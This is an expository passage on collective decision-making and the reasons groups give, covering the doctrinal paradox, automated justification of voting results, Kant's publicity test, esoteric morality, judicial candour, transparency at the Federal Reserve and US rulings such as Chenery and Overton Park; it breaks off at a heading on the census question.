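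A group can also give up completeness and accept a proposition only if it has a very large majority. For *k* propositions, counting each with its negation as one, a share of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* is enough to prevent contradictions. The contract case has three propositions, so each needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means at least seven on a court of nine. If "contract", "breach" and "not both" each had seven votes, at most two judges would reject each one. At least three judges would then have accepted all three, which no consistent judge could do. But the group may reach no judgement at all. On the court of three, a proposition would need a unanimous vote, and there is no proposition on which all three judges agree.

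Systematicity is the most natural condition for a court to give up, because the law already treats liability as a consequence of other findings. In what List and Pettit call the premise-driven approach, the judges vote on the contract and the breach, then derive the verdict from those votes. In the conclusion-driven approach, each judge reasons privately and the court counts only the votes on liability.

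### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

If the judges vote on the premises, the court can publish findings that support its verdict, and other courts can apply the same reasoning. But the defendant loses even though most of the judges think he should win. In the company, the employees would give up their pay rise even though none of them wanted to. Voting on the conclusion avoids these results, but it may leave the group without a shared explanation for its decision.

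The two methods also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each condition, and all their errors are independent. The table shows how often the court reaches the correct verdict.

| What actually happened | Voting on premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Only one of the two | 90.7% | 93.1% |
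| Neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on premises correctly identifies more liable defendants, but it also holds more innocent ones liable. Which method is better depends on how common each situation is and how bad each mistake would be. *The doctrinal paradox* similarly concludes that a group can identify the best rule only after choosing a model of its members' judgements and a standard of performance.

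Under these assumptions, the two methods disagree in about 10 per cent of cases in which the defendant is liable. In very large groups, disagreement can become almost certain or almost impossible. If 60 per cent of members accept each condition independently, only 36 per cent accept both, so a large group will nearly always face the paradox. If 80 per cent accept each condition, 64 per cent accept both, and the paradox nearly disappears.

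Real judges discuss their cases and read the same precedents, so their votes are not independent. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. But David Cohen found related cases. In eleven decisions before 2010, the US Supreme Court held that a precedent was good law and applied to the case, but declined to uphold it.

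### How members can manipulate the result

Voting on premises gives some judges a reason to lie. Judge 2 thinks the defendant should win because there was no breach, but she knows the others will outvote her on that. She can still get the outcome she wants by using a pretext. If she votes that there was no contract, which she doesn't believe, the court will find the same by two to one, and the defendant will win.

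If the judges vote only on liability, she gains nothing by misreporting her view of the verdict, because a vote for liability can never help the defendant. But a judge who dislikes the defendant can vote against him without having to say that there was a contract or a breach.

Whoever frames the questions can also change the decision. Suppose the chair of the employees' meeting merges the questions about the danger and the guard into one, asking whether the guard would prevent a serious danger. Only one of the three employees accepts both parts, so this premise fails and they keep their pay rise, though no one has changed their mind or lied. List and Pettit add that people often disagree about which propositions are the premises, since one person may start from a proposition that another reaches as a conclusion.

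Kornhauser and Sager think that judges should confront the paradox openly and take a "metavote" on which method to use. Before voting, they would discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. This would at least make the choice of method deliberate. But by then the judges would know which verdict each method produces, so Judges 2 and 3 could choose to vote on the conclusion just because they want the defendant to win. A court could prevent this by choosing a method before it hears any cases, though it would be less able to fit the method to the case.

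### Agreeing on a result without agreeing on a theory

Members of a group often don't need to agree on a complete argument for their decision. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that judges typically try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the deeper principles. If they disagree about something abstract, they try to agree on something more specific.

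Suppose a company dismisses a worker for reporting a dangerous machine to the safety inspectorate. One judge wants to protect her because such reports prevent accidents. Another thinks people have a right to speak out about danger, and a third thinks the company has treated a loyal employee unfairly. All three can sign an opinion holding that an employer may not dismiss a worker for reporting a hazard to the inspectorate. The opinion gives only part of each judge's rationale, because it omits the principle that persuaded that judge.

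In the contract case, Judges 2 and 3 agree that the defendant is not liable, but they don't share even a narrow explanation.

Sunstein considers these agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different values to show each other respect. The court rules against one side without declaring that side's fundamental beliefs wrong. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also describes the reverse, in which people drafting a constitution may agree on an abstract phrase such as "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about what it protects. This lets them adopt the constitution but leaves much of the disagreement for later courts.

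The main objection is that narrow agreements give little guidance in new cases. Suppose the next worker reports a dangerous machine to a newspaper. The first judge will ask whether press coverage prevents accidents, the second will probably protect the worker, and the third may think she was disloyal. The judges didn't say in their earlier opinion which of these considerations matters, so a lower court has to guess. *Legal Doctrine on Collegial Courts* examines the wider question of when courts with several judges can be expected to produce a meaningful rule, and finds that group decision-making affects how coherent and determinate legal doctrine is.

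A defender of Sunstein can reply that insisting on a common theory may be worse. The judges might have failed to decide the case, or two of them might have signed a theory they rejected. A narrow opinion also leaves them free to learn from later cases, much as Schauer's cautious judge avoids committing herself to a broad reason. The objection matters more for a supreme court, whose decisions thousands of people rely on, than for a committee awarding a single prize. The court could reduce the problem by having each judge publish her own grounds alongside the joint opinion, so that lawyers could reasonably guess how each would vote in the newspaper case.

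### Deriving a winner from shared principles

Voters in an election may give no reasons. Researchers in computational social choice, which uses methods from computer science to study group decisions, have asked whether a program could still justify the result.

*Arguing about Voting Rules* (Cailloux and Endriss, 2016) considers three voters and three options. Two voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, and the third ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. The Borda rule gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so *a* wins with four points, against three for *b* and two for *c*. The veto rule picks the option that the fewest voters rank last, which is *b*. A supporter of *b* could therefore ask why the group should accept *a*.

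A program could answer with an argument that doesn't mention the Borda rule:

1. If only the first voter had voted, *a* should have won, because it is her favourite.
2. If only the other two had voted, all three options should have tied, because the two rankings are exact opposites.
3. When we combine the two groups, *a* should win, because it is the only option that wins in both.

Each step applies an *axiom*, a general principle about how votes should determine a winner. The third step uses *reinforcement*, the axiom that if two separate groups of voters have any winners in common, exactly those options should win when the groups vote together. Cailloux and Endriss devised an algorithm that constructs an argument of this kind for the Borda winner in any election.

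Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, extended the idea to other sets of axioms. They define a justification as a set of axioms, called its normative basis, and an explanation that applies those axioms to particular votes. The explanation must force the outcome and contain no unnecessary steps. The axioms must come from a list provided in advance, ideally of principles the audience accepts, and at least one voting rule must satisfy all of them. Without this last condition, a program could use contradictory axioms to justify any result. To find a justification, the program starts from the assumption that the outcome being justified did not occur, then searches for applications of the axioms that contradict this assumption.

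### When two outcomes both have a justification

The same votes can support different outcomes if people start from different axioms. *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions* (Boixel, Endriss and Nardi, 2022) gives an example in which five wine experts rank three Italian wines.

| | Experts 1 and 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Chianti | Brunello | Brunello | Amarone |
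| Second choice | Brunello | Amarone | Chianti | Chianti |
| Third choice | Amarone | Chianti | Amarone | Brunello |

Three of the five prefer Chianti to Brunello, and three prefer it to Amarone. According to the *Condorcet principle*, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote should be the only winner, so Chianti wins.

But one can also justify a tie between Chianti and Brunello. Experts 1 and 4 both put Amarone last, so it shouldn't win, and they rank the other two wines in opposite orders, so those should tie. The other three experts' rankings form a circle, with each wine first once, second once and third once, so all three wines should tie. Only Chianti and Brunello win in both groups, so by reinforcement they should tie overall.

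Boixel and Endriss proved that the same set of axioms cannot justify two different outcomes for the same votes. If the experts agree on their axioms before voting, nobody can switch axioms afterwards to get the result they want. If they don't, an organiser who wants Chianti to win can cite the Condorcet principle, and one who wants a tie can cite the other axioms.

Even a plausible axiom can have results that some people reject. Cailloux and Endriss describe an election with 101 voters to illustrate Peter Fishburn's argument against the Condorcet principle. One option beats every other by at least 51 votes to 50, but nobody ranks it first and 19 voters rank it last of the nine options. A rival is the favourite of 50 voters, and nobody ranks it below fifth. Many people would think the rival should win.

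Boixel and Endriss tested seven axioms on all 216 possible elections with three voters and three options. In 204 of them, one option beats both others head to head. Even without the Condorcet principle, their program could justify that option as the sole winner in 168 of these elections, and it never found a justification for a different sole winner. So reasonable axioms may leave less room for manipulation in small elections than the wine example suggests. But these results don't show what happens in larger elections, where axioms conflict more often.

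A justification must also be short enough to follow. In *Explainable Voting*, Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) proved that the number of steps needed to explain a Borda result grows at most with the square of the number of options, and that this limit can't be improved much with their kind of axioms. Their explanation of a mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, with more than 3,000 voters was barely longer than one for an election with eight. But to follow the explanation for eight voters, the reader has to imagine 16 copies of each voter. Each step is simple, but the reason for taking it may be hard to see. According to *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024), explanations in a related approach tend to be shorter when the winner's margin is larger.

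### Does this justify the decision or only the outcome?

An argument from axioms gives justifying reasons for an outcome, but it isn't evidence of how the group reached that outcome. In the election with three voters, the argument for *a* would be just as good if an official had ignored the ballots and picked *a* by drawing lots, but the supporters of *b* would still have a legitimate complaint.

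Boixel and Endriss imagine a professional society whose statutes prescribe a voting rule that many members don't understand. The election committee publishes the anonymised ballots so that anyone can check the count. It also publishes a justification based on principles it hopes members will accept, which may differ from the principles behind the rule. Because the rule determines who wins, the committee can honestly offer this justification as an argument that the candidate should have won, as long as it doesn't claim that the principles it cites determined the result.

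The way a group decides and the reasons it gives can also coincide. In another example from the same paper, the staff of a research centre can't agree on a voting rule, so they rank the axioms by how convincing they find them. For each later decision, they look for the outcome that the best set of axioms can justify. The axioms are part of their decision procedure, so citing them accurately describes how the group combined its members' votes.

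Even then, the argument starts from the votes and leaves out the reasons for them. Suppose three managers each rank A above B because they enjoyed A's company at interview. Given those rankings, almost any reasonable axiom will justify appointing A. B could check every step of the argument without learning that the interview decided who was appointed.

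## Must one decide only on reasons one could state in public?

If all three managers ranked A first because they enjoyed his company, B could ask them to publish the reasons for their votes. She could ask only that they base their votes on reasons they could have published. Or she could ask that they believe any reasons they do publish.

People can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A voter in a secret ballot publishes nothing, but she may have voted on grounds she would happily explain to anyone. A police force planning to raid a gang can't announce the date without ruining the raid, though its reasons may be excellent. The manager who told B that the post required a certificate gave a reason she could safely state, but it wasn't the real one.

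Philosophers have mostly discussed the demand that reasons be publishable. A *publicity condition* requires that it be possible to state a principle or reason openly to the people it affects.

### Kant's test

The best-known publicity condition comes from Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). A *maxim*, in Kant's vocabulary, is the principle on which someone acts. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. His argument goes roughly like this:

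1. If someone would defeat her own purpose by revealing her maxim, she can succeed only by keeping it secret.
2. Revealing it would defeat her purpose because everyone would oppose her, and anyone could predict this just by thinking about the maxim.
3. Only one thing could make everyone oppose a maxim, which is that it threatens everyone with injustice.
4. Her maxim is therefore unjust.

One of Kant's examples is a state that makes treaties but intends to break them whenever its survival is at stake. If it announced this intention, other states would refuse to ally with it.

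The test can show that a maxim is unjust, but not that it is just. A ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels and still get his way, so his unjust maxim passes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out, the test also applies only to the maxim of an action, not to the person's actual motives. The hiring manager could announce that interviews count for 40 per cent without defeating her purpose, so her policy passes, even though her letter to B never mentioned the interview.

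The police raid shows what is wrong with the second and third steps. Publishing the date would ruin the raid, but only the gang would want to stop it, and not because it would be unjust to anyone. In 1996 the philosopher David Luban suggested that if publicity would frustrate a maxim, this is a sign of injustice only when whatever frustrates it has some moral justification. Small states that unite against an aggressor have such a justification, and gang members who hide from the police do not. This repair gives the right answers, but we must decide whose opposition is justified before we can apply the test, which was supposed to help us decide that kind of question.

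### Secret dates and public policies

Kant's defenders can also reply that the police and other inspectors only need to keep the details secret. Suppose a restaurant owner saves £2,000 a year by neglecting his kitchen, and the fine for a dirty kitchen is £10,000. If he knows when the inspector is coming, he can clean up the day before and keep most of the savings. But if the inspector visits 30 per cent of restaurants each year on unannounced days, he will pay an average of £3,000 a year in fines for neglecting the kitchen, so he is better off keeping it clean.

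Although the authority can't publish the inspection dates, it should publish the policy, because inspections don't deter owners who have never heard of them. Kant had a second principle for cases like this, that a maxim which *needs* publicity to achieve its purpose agrees with both justice and politics.

Governments use the same reply to defend a more extreme kind of secrecy. In the United States, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, because even its reason for withholding the document would reveal what it says. Lawyers call this a Glomar response. The agency can't explain the individual refusal, but legislators can openly debate the general rule that allows it.

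Almost any policy can pass Kant's test if its defenders describe it generally enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Luban, imagines courts that aim at peace but keep it best when people believe the courts aim at justice. The courts could not announce this without losing the benefit, but they could announce that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another whenever that serves the real goal better. Both descriptions cover the same deception, and Kant gave no rule for choosing between them.

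The inspection policy is still much easier to defend than the courts' policy. Restaurant owners know what the inspector looks for, how often she comes and what the penalty is. They also learn the secret date when she arrives, so they can complain if she visits one owner every month and his competitor never. People who read the courts' announcement would not know which goal the courts were hiding, or when they were hiding it. A public policy of secrecy is a good answer to Kant only if it is specific enough for the people affected to judge it and someone can check afterwards that officials kept to it.

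### Principles that people can check

John Rawls made publicity part of his theory of justice. He thought that everyone should know the principles governing their society's basic institutions, and know that everyone else knows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his requirement into three parts. The principles must not depend on anyone's ignorance of them. People must be able to work out what the principles require from information they can get, and to verify that others are, on the whole, complying.

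One argument for deciding only on reasons one could state in public is that people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just. They can't see this if the principles are secret or nobody can tell whether others follow them, so public principles will probably last longer. This argument depends on a claim about psychology, and it helps only if the institutions really are just, since it would also be an argument for keeping a popular injustice stable. Another argument, based on autonomy, is that a citizen can't freely endorse the rules that constrain her if nobody will tell her what justifies them.

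G. A. Cohen objected that some good principles fail Rawls's requirement. Suppose a couple believe that neither should do more housework than the other without good reason, and the husband says his back hurts too much to wash up. To check whether he is complying, one would have to know how bad the pain is and what else each of them has done that month. Nobody would give up the principle because compliance is so hard to check. Cohen thought justice often requires only an honest effort.

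Defenders of Rawls can answer that verification matters more when a principle demands a lot. Someone who gives up a career she loves for the sake of the worst off has a stronger claim than someone who only has to wash up to know that the principle requires this of her and that others are doing their share.

### Acts that are right only in secret

Publicity is a particular problem for utilitarians, because publishing a principle has consequences of its own. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. Either would be a disaster if everyone practised it, but people can safely agree that celibacy is permissible because most will want to marry anyway. If people agreed that lying was permissible whenever it did more good than harm, their reluctance to lie would fade. Some lies might therefore be right only as long as most people believe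 that lying is wrong.

Sidgwick concluded in a published book that secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under it, an elite would know the true moral standard and manage everyone else with simpler rules that the elite did not believe. Mansfield advised a colonial governor to keep quiet about his reasons because he would state them badly, whereas Sidgwick's utilitarian could state hers well but keeps quiet because of what people would do if they believed her.

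In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick. They accept that consequentialism implies an *esoteric morality*, in which it can be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly, but argue that this doesn't count against the theory. In the Polish translation, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), they give an example for each part of Sidgwick's claim.

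The first concerns how much people should give to the poor. A consequentialist may believe that well-off people should give away everything they can spare, but also that asking for that much in public would put most of them off. Suppose she addresses 1,000 people who each earn £50,000 and could spare £20,000. If she asks for everything they can spare and 10 of them agree, she raises £200,000. If she asks for a tenth of their income and 300 agree, she raises £1.5 million. She should publicly recommend a tenth, give more herself, and tell a friend the truth if he asks privately and is one of the few who could live up to it.

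In the second example, an officer teaches harsh interrogation to a few specialists whom he trusts to use it only in extreme emergencies, and teaches everyone else that they must treat prisoners humanely. In the third, a general lets off a deserter who has two small children, but keeps this secret because the army would fight worse if soldiers knew that fathers could desert without punishment.

The last example is the hardest to accept. A surgeon is operating on the brain of a patient whose organs could save four others. He could let the patient die on the table, and nobody would suspect him. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that killing the patient would be right if the surgeon could be certain that it would stay secret and that he would not be tempted to do it again in riskier conditions. They also say that nobody should recommend it, even privately, and that real doctors should never consider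 it.

A simple calculation suggests why real doctors should not kill in secret, even to save more lives. Suppose the surgeon would save a net three lives, but exposure would frighten so many people away from hospitals that 1,000 would die. The killing then does more harm than good if the chance of exposure is above 3 in 1,000. No surgeon can estimate his chance of being caught that precisely, and because he acts in secret, nobody else will correct his estimate. In milder cases too, someone who acts secretly because she trusts her own calculation hides it from the people most likely to find a mistake in it.

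This argument concerns how to decide, so it leaves the consequentialist criterion of rightness unchanged. Brad Hooker wants to change the criterion as well. As a rule-consequentialist, he holds roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Since people must be able to generally accept the rules, publicity is part of his theory. In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer that if blaming and punishing are also judged by their consequences, an act could be right even though it would also be right for everyone else to condemn and punish the person who did it.

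De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that people should use rules both to make decisions and as their public morality. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) argues that if nobody should be blamed for following the best rules of this kind, there are strong reasons to say that those rules also determine what is right and wrong.

An act-utilitarian can answer by distinguishing wrongness from blame, as Smart did when he said that a man who unknowingly rescued Hitler had acted wrongly but deserved praise. That answer is consistent, but it leaves the word "wrong" with little public use, because people would go on praising and blaming according to the rules.

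Publicity conditions also face a more general objection. Railton's demon, who punishes people for reasoning in the wrong way, could also punish them for teaching Kant's own theory. A sensible Kantian might then keep the theory secret, but that wouldn't make it false. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of the condition and finds the usual arguments for each unsuccessful.

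Esoteric morality makes its followers harder to believe, because a listener who knows that a speaker accepts it can't tell from her public advice alone what she thinks is right. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Singer once argued for a far more demanding standard of giving and later promoted a target of about 10 per cent. Caplan suspects that Singer never changed his mind and only decided that the truth would put people off. Singer has hardly hidden the demanding view, though, since he has published it too.

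### Offering reasons that are not one's own

Rawls's doctrine of *public reason* also holds that citizens who want to justify the use of political power should appeal only to reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. A Christian may refuse to have an abortion for religious reasons, but if she wants the law to forbid abortion, she should find an argument that doesn't depend on her faith.

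The doctrine may encourage her to be insincere. Suppose she argues that abortion endangers women's health, although she finds the evidence for this unconvincing. Her opponents could refute the argument without changing her view of abortion. Micah Schwartzman argued in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011) that citizens should offer only public reasons they themselves believe. Debate can correct people's mistakes only if they say what they actually think.

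This leaves open what she should do if she believes the health argument is sound but would never have become interested in the subject without her faith. She would then regard the argument as a justifying reason, but it would not be her motivating reason. The philosopher Robert Audi held that citizens who advocate restrictive laws should also be sufficiently *motivated* by a secular reason. This rule is harder to follow, because people are often wrong about what motivates them, whereas she can usually tell whether she finds an argument convincing.

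Gerald Gaus and other *convergence* theorists avoid much of the problem by dropping the requirement that reasons be shared. In their view, a law is justified if each reasonable citizen has sufficient reason to accept it by her own standards. A Christian might support a weekly day of rest because of the Sabbath, and a trade unionist because workers need time to recover, without either having to pretend to hold the other's view.

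If the trade unionist is an atheist, may he tell the Christian that the Bible supports the law? Jonathan Quong objected that a citizen can't sincerely offer someone a justification that he thinks rests on a false belief. Convergence theorists can reply that a person may be justified in believing something false, given her evidence and her other beliefs. Rawls himself allowed people to argue from other people's beliefs, as long as they were open about doing so. The atheist deceives no one if he says "I don't believe this, but you do, and it supports the law", but he is offering a pretext if he quotes scripture as though he believed it.

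Convergence, like Sunstein's narrow agreements between judges, gives little guidance in new cases. If a shop asks to open on the day of rest and give its staff a different day off, the trade unionist may not object, but the Christian probably will.

### Should judges always mean what they write?

The case for sincerity is stronger for judges than for citizens, because a judge can force people to obey her and other judges will follow her reasoning. In *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987), David Shapiro argued that all the other limits on judges depend on candour, because statutes and precedents can't restrain a judge who feels free to believe one thing about them and write another. A judge who knows that the precedent is against her could misstate it, and the losing party would then appeal against reasoning that played no part in the decision.

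Some critics regard candour as only one value among several. Scott Idleman argued in *A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor* (1995) that judges should also consider others, such as public confidence in the courts. The political scientist Martin Shapiro went further and thought that courts have to deny that they make law, because a losing party will more readily accept a defeat required by law than one based on a stranger's opinion.

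These critics are in effect defending the imaginary courts that pursue peace and talk about justice. Their argument has the same weakness, which is that the benefit lasts only until people find out. They also overlook the effect on other judges, who can't tell that the stated ground is false and may apply it to cases it was never meant for.

The best case for lying about one's reasons arises when the law is cruel. A judge in the United States in the 1850s might have believed that the law clearly required him to send a runaway slave back to her owner. He could have applied the law, resigned, openly refused, or pretended to find a defect in the owner's papers. Pretending might have been the only way to free her, and it is hard to say that he should have been candid instead. But the lie would have been right because slavery was monstrous, so the example does little to support lying in an ordinary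 dispute about tax or insurance.

A judge who has a duty not to lie may still leave things out. On a court with several members, a judge writing for the majority may have to omit the argument that persuaded her if her colleagues reject it. If she believes the remaining grounds are sufficient, her opinion is sincere, though it gives only part of her reasoning. If she thinks they fail without the missing argument, she should write separately.

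### Can publicity improve a hypocrite?

People who demand published reasons often hope that publication will improve the decision. Mill opposed the secret ballot for this reason in 1861. He thought that a vote was a trust to be used for the public good, and that merely having to account for their conduct strongly encouraged people to act in ways they could decently defend. Jeremy Bentham preferred secret elections, because a voter whose landlord can see his vote may have to answer to the landlord instead of the public.

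The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster claimed that publicity helps even when politicians are selfish and dishonest, an effect he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". An audience expects politicians to argue from general principles, so a speaker who only wants to protect his own interests has to find a principle that happens to support them, and he has to keep to it afterwards. Suppose a councillor who owns a shop opposes a new bypass on the ground that the council should protect small businesses. If he opposes a car park the next year that would help a rival's shop, people will see that he never cared about small businesses. Elster added that people dislike saying things they don't believe, so the councillor may eventually come to believe in his principle.

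The evidence is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Nina Eliasoph, who found that American activists talked about justice and the common good in private but appealed more to their own interests in front of an audience. Daniel Naurin found a similar trend among industry lobbyists in the European Union. This is the opposite of what Elster predicted. But activists and lobbyists may be a poor test, because the public expects them to speak for a particular group, while a member of parliament who did the same would look worse.

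Publicity can also make people stubborn. James Madison said that the delegates who drafted the US constitution in 1787 could change their minds because they met in secret. If they had first committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to stay consistent. The same pressure that keeps Elster's councillor to a good principle would then have stopped honest delegates from abandoning a bad one.

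Experts also face pressure to act on reasons that outsiders understand. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, gives the example of rating charities by how little they spend on overheads. The measure looks sensible to donors who know little about charities, but many specialists think it is a bad one, because a charity may need to spend money on skilled staff. Once donors rely on the ratings, charities have to cut their overheads anyway.

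### When watching an adviser makes the advice worse

Economists have worked out how observing decision-makers could make their decisions worse, even if nobody has a selfish interest in the policy itself. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2002; final version 2005), Prat describes an expert who cares only about looking competent, and distinguishes between observing what the expert did and observing how it turned out.

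Suppose an adviser must say whether the economy is about to change. There is a 50% chance that a change is coming and a 50% chance that the adviser is good at the job. A good adviser always detects a coming change, but when none is coming, his signal is no better than a coin toss. A bad adviser's signal is always a coin toss. Assume for now that advisers report their signals honestly. The table shows the probability the employer should assign to the adviser being good.

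| | A change came | No change came |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser predicted a change | 67% | 50% |
| Adviser predicted no change | 0% | 50% |

Predicting a change never looks worse than predicting no change, and it looks much better if a change comes. So an adviser who receives a "no change" signal will still predict a change. Once all advisers do this, their advice is worthless, so the employer makes the right decision only half the time and learns nothing about which advisers are good.

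Now suppose the employer sees only whether the adviser's decision succeeded, not what it was. The adviser looks best if he succeeds, so he follows his signal. A good adviser is right 75 per cent of the time and a bad one 50 per cent, so the employer gets the right decision 62.5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the adviser is good is 60 per cent after a success and 33 per cent after a failure. The employer therefore gets better decisions and learns more about the adviser than if the decision were visible too.

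This happens only if one signal reflects much better on the adviser than the other. Prat also finds that observing actions is safer when people are more likely to observe the results, because an adviser who fakes the impressive signal will be caught more often.

*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that judging experts by results can go wrong too when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a bridge is unsafe. Closing a safe bridge would cost £1 million, and leaving an unsafe one open would cost £50 million. She should close it, since the expected cost is £0.9 million if she closes it and £5 million if she leaves it open. But if her reputation depends on how often she is right, she will leave it open, because there is a 90 per cent chance that it is safe.

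### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US central bank, provided an unusual chance to test these ideas. For years the staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members did not know that the staff kept the transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish new ones with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected people to read it. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned that publication would lead members to read out bland statements instead of trying out half-formed ideas.

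Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to record when members voiced disagreement in discussion, which happens more often than dissenting votes. After 1993, members became less willing to disagree openly with Greenspan's interest rate proposals. This fits the theory that experts who worry about their careers avoid contradicting a respected colleague in public.

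A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The economy was calmer in the later 1990s, and Greenspan's reputation had grown. Chairs also have great influence whether or not anyone publishes a transcript. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes wide and lasting disagreements within the committee and attributes its united front to the chair's power. Members may also have moved their arguments to private conversations before the meetings, in which case the transcripts would show less disagreement than there was.

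Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, dealt with some of these problems by comparing members with each other. They reasoned that publication should affect newcomers more than veterans, because newcomers have more to prove, whereas a calmer economy should affect everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that veterans went from asking ten questions per meeting to nine and newcomers from ten to six. The veterans' drop of one would reflect changes that affected everyone, and the newcomers' additional drop of three would be the estimated effect of publication on people with reputations to make.

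They measured what members talked about with a program that groups words which tend to occur together into topics. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures after 1993, which suggests that they prepared better. When it then discussed what to do about interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised, which suggests conformity.

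To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members later took up the topics each speaker had raised. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, so the researchers concluded that better preparation probably outweighed conformity. But influence on a conversation is only indirect evidence of good decisions. The study doesn't show that interest rates were closer to what the economy needed, and it can't detect an effect that was equally strong for newcomers and veterans.

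The result also comes from a committee that publishes its transcripts after a five-year delay. A live broadcast might have made newcomers much more cautious. Elster himself recommended that the writers of a constitution discuss it privately in committee and then defend it in an open assembly, so that they can change their minds freely but can make only bargains they are prepared to justify.

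## How do courts handle reasons that may not be the real ones?

A committee can debate in private and publish only the reasons it is prepared to defend. People who suspect that these weren't its real reasons can sometimes go to court. This section mainly uses examples from United States law because American judges have separate rules for the reasons given by government agencies, employers and prosecutors, and treat their own reasons differently from all three.

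### Holding an agency to the grounds it gave

The basic rule for agencies comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, to approve a plan to reorganise the company. While the SEC considered successive plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. The final plan would have converted those shares into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million.

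The SEC accepted that the managers had bought the shares openly and at a fair price. It still ordered them to surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest, because it thought earlier court decisions barred people in their position of trust from trading during a reorganisation. The Supreme Court found no such rule in those decisions.

By then the SEC's lawyers had a better argument, which was that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and that the SEC's long experience justified a strict rule against trading by managers. The Court agreed that the SEC had the power to adopt such a rule. But it refused to uphold the order on that basis, because a court must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and the SEC had not relied on this one when it made the order.

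A higher court will uphold a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, since sending the case back would only waste time. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds legislation on grounds Congress never stated. The Court treated the SEC differently because Congress had entrusted this kind of policy judgement to the SEC alone, and judges who supplied the missing policy reason would be making the SEC's decision for it.

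Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the Court was sending the case back only so that the SEC could reword its opinion. This is largely what happened. On its second attempt, as the Supreme Court recounted in 1947, the SEC "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time the Court upheld the order.

The Chenery rule therefore can't ensure that an agency's reasons are sincere, because the agency can keep its decision and find a better reason for it. But in the second order the SEC had to take responsibility for its own policy, which critics could attack directly instead of arguing about old cases on the duties of trustees.

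### Asking officials what they were thinking

Someone who doubts an official's stated reasons might want to question him under oath. The market agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards questioned the Secretary of Agriculture this way after he limited the rates they could charge. A trial judge let them ask him how he had consulted his staff and how carefully he had studied the evidence, which filled 1,340 printed pages and thousands more pages of exhibits. They stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in their favour.

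In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said the Secretary should never have been asked these questions. It reasoned that questioning a judge this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that officials who decide similar disputes deserve the same respect. Another reason for caution, which the Court did not mention, is that even an honest official may be wrong about why he decided as he did.

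Thirty years later, the Supreme Court explained the limits of this protection in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Federal law allowed the Secretary of Transportation to approve a road through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He approved a highway through Overton Park in Memphis without making formal findings. When local citizens sued, the government defended his decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Court dismissed these as "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for a review of the record he had before him when he decided.

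The Court added that the trial judge could make the officials testify if the record didn't explain the decision. But if officials made findings when they reached a decision, challengers need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they can question those officials. Officials therefore have a good reason to write down their grounds before anyone sues. A record made before a lawsuit is harder to tailor to it, but it also protects an official who wrote down a respectable reason that wasn't his real one.

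### The census question

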